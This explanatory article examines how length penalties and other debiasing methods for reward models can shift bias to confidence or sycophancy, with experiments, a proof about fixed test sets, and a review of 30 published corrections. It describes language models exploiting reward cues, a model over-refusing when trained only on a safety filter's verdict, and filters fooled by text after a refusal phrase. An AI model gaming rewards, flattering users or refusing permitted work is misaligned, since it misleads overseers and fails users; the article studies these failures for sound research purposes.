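A reward model is a classifier that scores responses, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, so if the scores depend on a cue such as length, the language model learns to produce that cue. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, one labelled "preferred" and the other "rejected". *UNMASK* found that such data can contain strong length and format cues.

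Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that penalizing every token to correct for a length cue can push the language model towards another cue that correlates with length.

### The penalised score

The formula they study is

penalised score = *R* − λ × (tokens / 100)

where *R* is the reward model's score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the reward model gives a 300-token answer a score of 10 and a 500-token answer a score of 20.

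| λ | 300-token answer | 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| 8 | −14 | −20 |

An answer that is 200 tokens longer has to beat the shorter one by more than 8 points at λ = 4 and by more than 16 at λ = 8. The penalty is the same whether the extra tokens are padding, a caveat or a necessary step.

### Shorter answers and worse recall

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with an existing reward model and λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They used four random seeds for each setting. At every step, the model wrote four answers to a prompt, and training raised the probability of those that scored above the average of the four. Answers could have at most 256 tokens.

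| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a sign of a right answer | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
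| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the model also got far more open questions wrong while stating slightly more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed this. Training without the penalty had no such effect, so the penalty was the cause. The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, because the 95% interval for accuracy on open questions at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to distinguish from chance.

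The researchers' explanation is that hedging takes words, so dropping hedges saves tokens. It may also raise the score, since earlier studies found that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence. This is plausible, but the researchers did not directly test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. They also measured confidence by asking for a number on trivia questions, which is different from a confident tone in ordinary answers. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in overconfidence came from worse answers. The experiment is strong evidence that the length penalty had a harmful side effect, but weaker evidence that reliance moved from length to confidence.

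A length penalty might also favour sycophancy. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the training experiment, however, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a right answer when a user objected.

The side effect may also differ between training runs. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025) that used the same kind of penalty with different models, and the remaining problem there was too many cautious refusals.

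### Why a fixed test set cannot tell the outcomes apart

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses, for instance by counting how often it prefers the better of two. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score of this kind can distinguish a bias that has gone from one that has moved. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a reward model's score is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and true quality, although only quality should count.
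2. The correction removes length, so the new score is confidence plus quality.
3. The test set contains answers in which the three features are unrelated. Any result on it depends only on those answers and their scores, so it is the same whichever language model the developer trains afterwards. This holds even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.
4. The developer could start from any of four language models, which differ in how the features go together in their answers. Training that rewards one feature also moves the features that correlate with it.
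5. The correction therefore has a different effect on each of the four models, although the test result was the same for all of them.

The values in the table are calculated on a scale where a rewarded feature rises by 1 if nothing else affects it. Each arrow goes from the average after training on the old score to the average after training on the corrected score.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence | Quality | Outcome |
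|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Better answers, but more confidence too |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.1 → 1 | Bias relocated |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, longer answers tend to be less confident, so the old score's reward for length kept confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise, even though the corrected score gives confidence no more weight than before.

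The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where the table has −0.5. With +0.5, confidence falls after the correction, but Lamparth and colleagues still call this substitution because their definition covers any change in another unwanted cue. That definition seems too broad, since a fall in an unwanted cue is usually welcome. The proof still holds if the sign is reversed, and the cue then increases.

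Tests that only count correct rankings also miss changes in the spread of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings the same, but the language model then trains as if the limit on how far it may drift from its starting point were half as strict. Subtracting a length term usually changes the spread, so it can alter the strength of training without affecting ranking accuracy.

The proof shows that a fixed test can fail, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also applies only when the test answers differ from those the language model writes. Fixed tests still provide some information. Wen and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment that reward models' accuracy on a fixed benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.75 with how well they worked when used to train a model or select its answers.

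### Testing on the optimised model's own answers

The alternative is to train one language model with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, then compare their answers. A version that needs less compute skips the training and uses each reward model to pick the best of many answers to each prompt. Either way, the developer measures how much true quality and each unwanted cue changed. These measurements distinguish the four outcomes in the table. Lamparth and colleagues also prove this, but it follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes.

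The measurements are hard to obtain in practice. The developer needs a stand-in for true quality, and multiple-choice accuracy would have been a bad one in the Llama experiment. The developer also has to list the cues in advance, and a bias can move to a cue that is not on the list. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with at least two unrelated starting models.

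### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such measurements in 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or in related training methods.

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Answer quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Answer quality rose, but other cues were not adequately tracked | 12 |
| No usable measurement of the effect on answer quality | 13 |

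None of the 30 works reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another cue, and none measured confidence in the optimised model's answers. Even so, the 12 works in the middle row may well describe real improvements.

One of the five failures involved balancing response lengths in the training data, much like the length matching that worked well for classifying Yelp reviews. Bu and colleagues (2025) tried this as a baseline, and the resulting language model's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before this training. A GPT-4o judge compared these answers with those of a model trained without balancing. It preferred the balanced model's answers in 25% of comparisons and the other model's in 45%, so some of the lost length had probably been useful.

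*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) notes that earlier methods generally correct one bias at a time. Correcting several at once leaves fewer cues for training to exploit, but the optimised model still needs testing. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) trains a reward model against several cues together, including length, variety of vocabulary and sycophancy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the model's scores were almost uncorrelated with the three cues measured, but nobody checked whether reliance had moved to a fourth.

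### Two length corrections on five reward models

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published corrections. The first, post-hoc reward calibration (Huang and colleagues, 2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts the curve from the scores. The second, from *One Bias After Another* (2026), finds the direction in the reward model's activations that separates long from short answers to the same prompt, and removes it.

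A small language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the answer it scored highest, before and after correction. In the table, the correlation is between score and length among answers to the same prompt. The win rate, adjusted for length, is how often a judge preferred the corrected model's picks to the original model's, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | Curve subtracted | Direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed |
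|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037, measured over all prompts together. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones compared with each other, three of the five reward models depended on length more than before.

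The two measurements can differ because some prompts need longer answers than others. Suppose scores rise by 2 points per 100 words across prompts, but length makes no difference among answers to any one prompt. Subtracting the overall trend then takes 2 points from the longer of two answers to the same prompt for every 100 extra words, which creates a bias towards short answers.

Removing the direction did better, but three of the researchers had helped develop that method, and they did not tune the rival method to each reward model. Removing the direction also failed on the Allen model, where the win rate fell to 46.2% even though the correlation moved close to zero. So even the better length measurement did not predict whether the chosen answers would improve. The researchers did not track other cues in this test, so they could not tell whether reliance had moved to another cue or the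 correction had gone too far.

### When nobody optimises against the classifier

Retraining a news classifier or spam filter to ignore one cue can also make it rely more on another. Lamparth and colleagues cite *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which found this shift in image classifiers trained against one known shortcut. Testing a text classifier only for the targeted cue would miss such a shift. Subtracting an overall length trend can also create a new bias within each outlet or topic, for the same reason that it can within each prompt. Removing known cues sometimes changes little, as with the strongest words in Verma's classifier and the shortcut features in Fomin's.

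The impossibility proof does not apply in the same way, because it depends on training that changes the texts being scored. If nobody adjusts articles to suit a news classifier, a weak leftover cue causes errors only in articles where it happens to be associated with the wrong label. A developer can estimate how often that happens from a labelled sample of the articles the classifier will receive. The developer has to include new sources in the sample and update it as the news changes, but doesn't have to train a second model to find out what those articles will look like.

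### When an output safety filter comes under pressure

An output safety filter is in nearly the same position as a fixed classifier if it only blocks responses and its verdicts never influence how the AI system writes. Tests on a fresh sample of the system's responses then fairly represent how the filter performs in ordinary use, until the developer changes the system.

The filter acts as a reward model once a developer trains the system on its scores. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a language model that became almost perfectly safe when the filter's verdict was the only reward, mainly by refusing a very large share of requests. A hybrid reward that also penalised excessive refusals and took account of response quality avoided this over-refusal. It raised the safety rate from about 60% to over 97%, as measured by WildGuard, a different filter.

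Using a different filter for the final test is a sensible precaution, but two filters can rely on the same cue. *When Refusal Looks Safe* studies a fault where filters tend to pass harmful text that follows a refusal phrase. If both filters had this fault, training could produce more of these harmful responses, and the results from both filters would still improve. People would have to read a sample of the trained model's responses to notice the problem.

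Milder pressure can arise without training. A system selects for whatever the filter scores well when it writes several responses and shows the one with the best safety score, or when it rewrites a blocked response until it passes. Attackers do the same when they vary a request until a harmful answer gets through. In these cases, a low error rate on ordinary responses can be misleading, so the developer needs to test the filter on the responses that remain after this selection.
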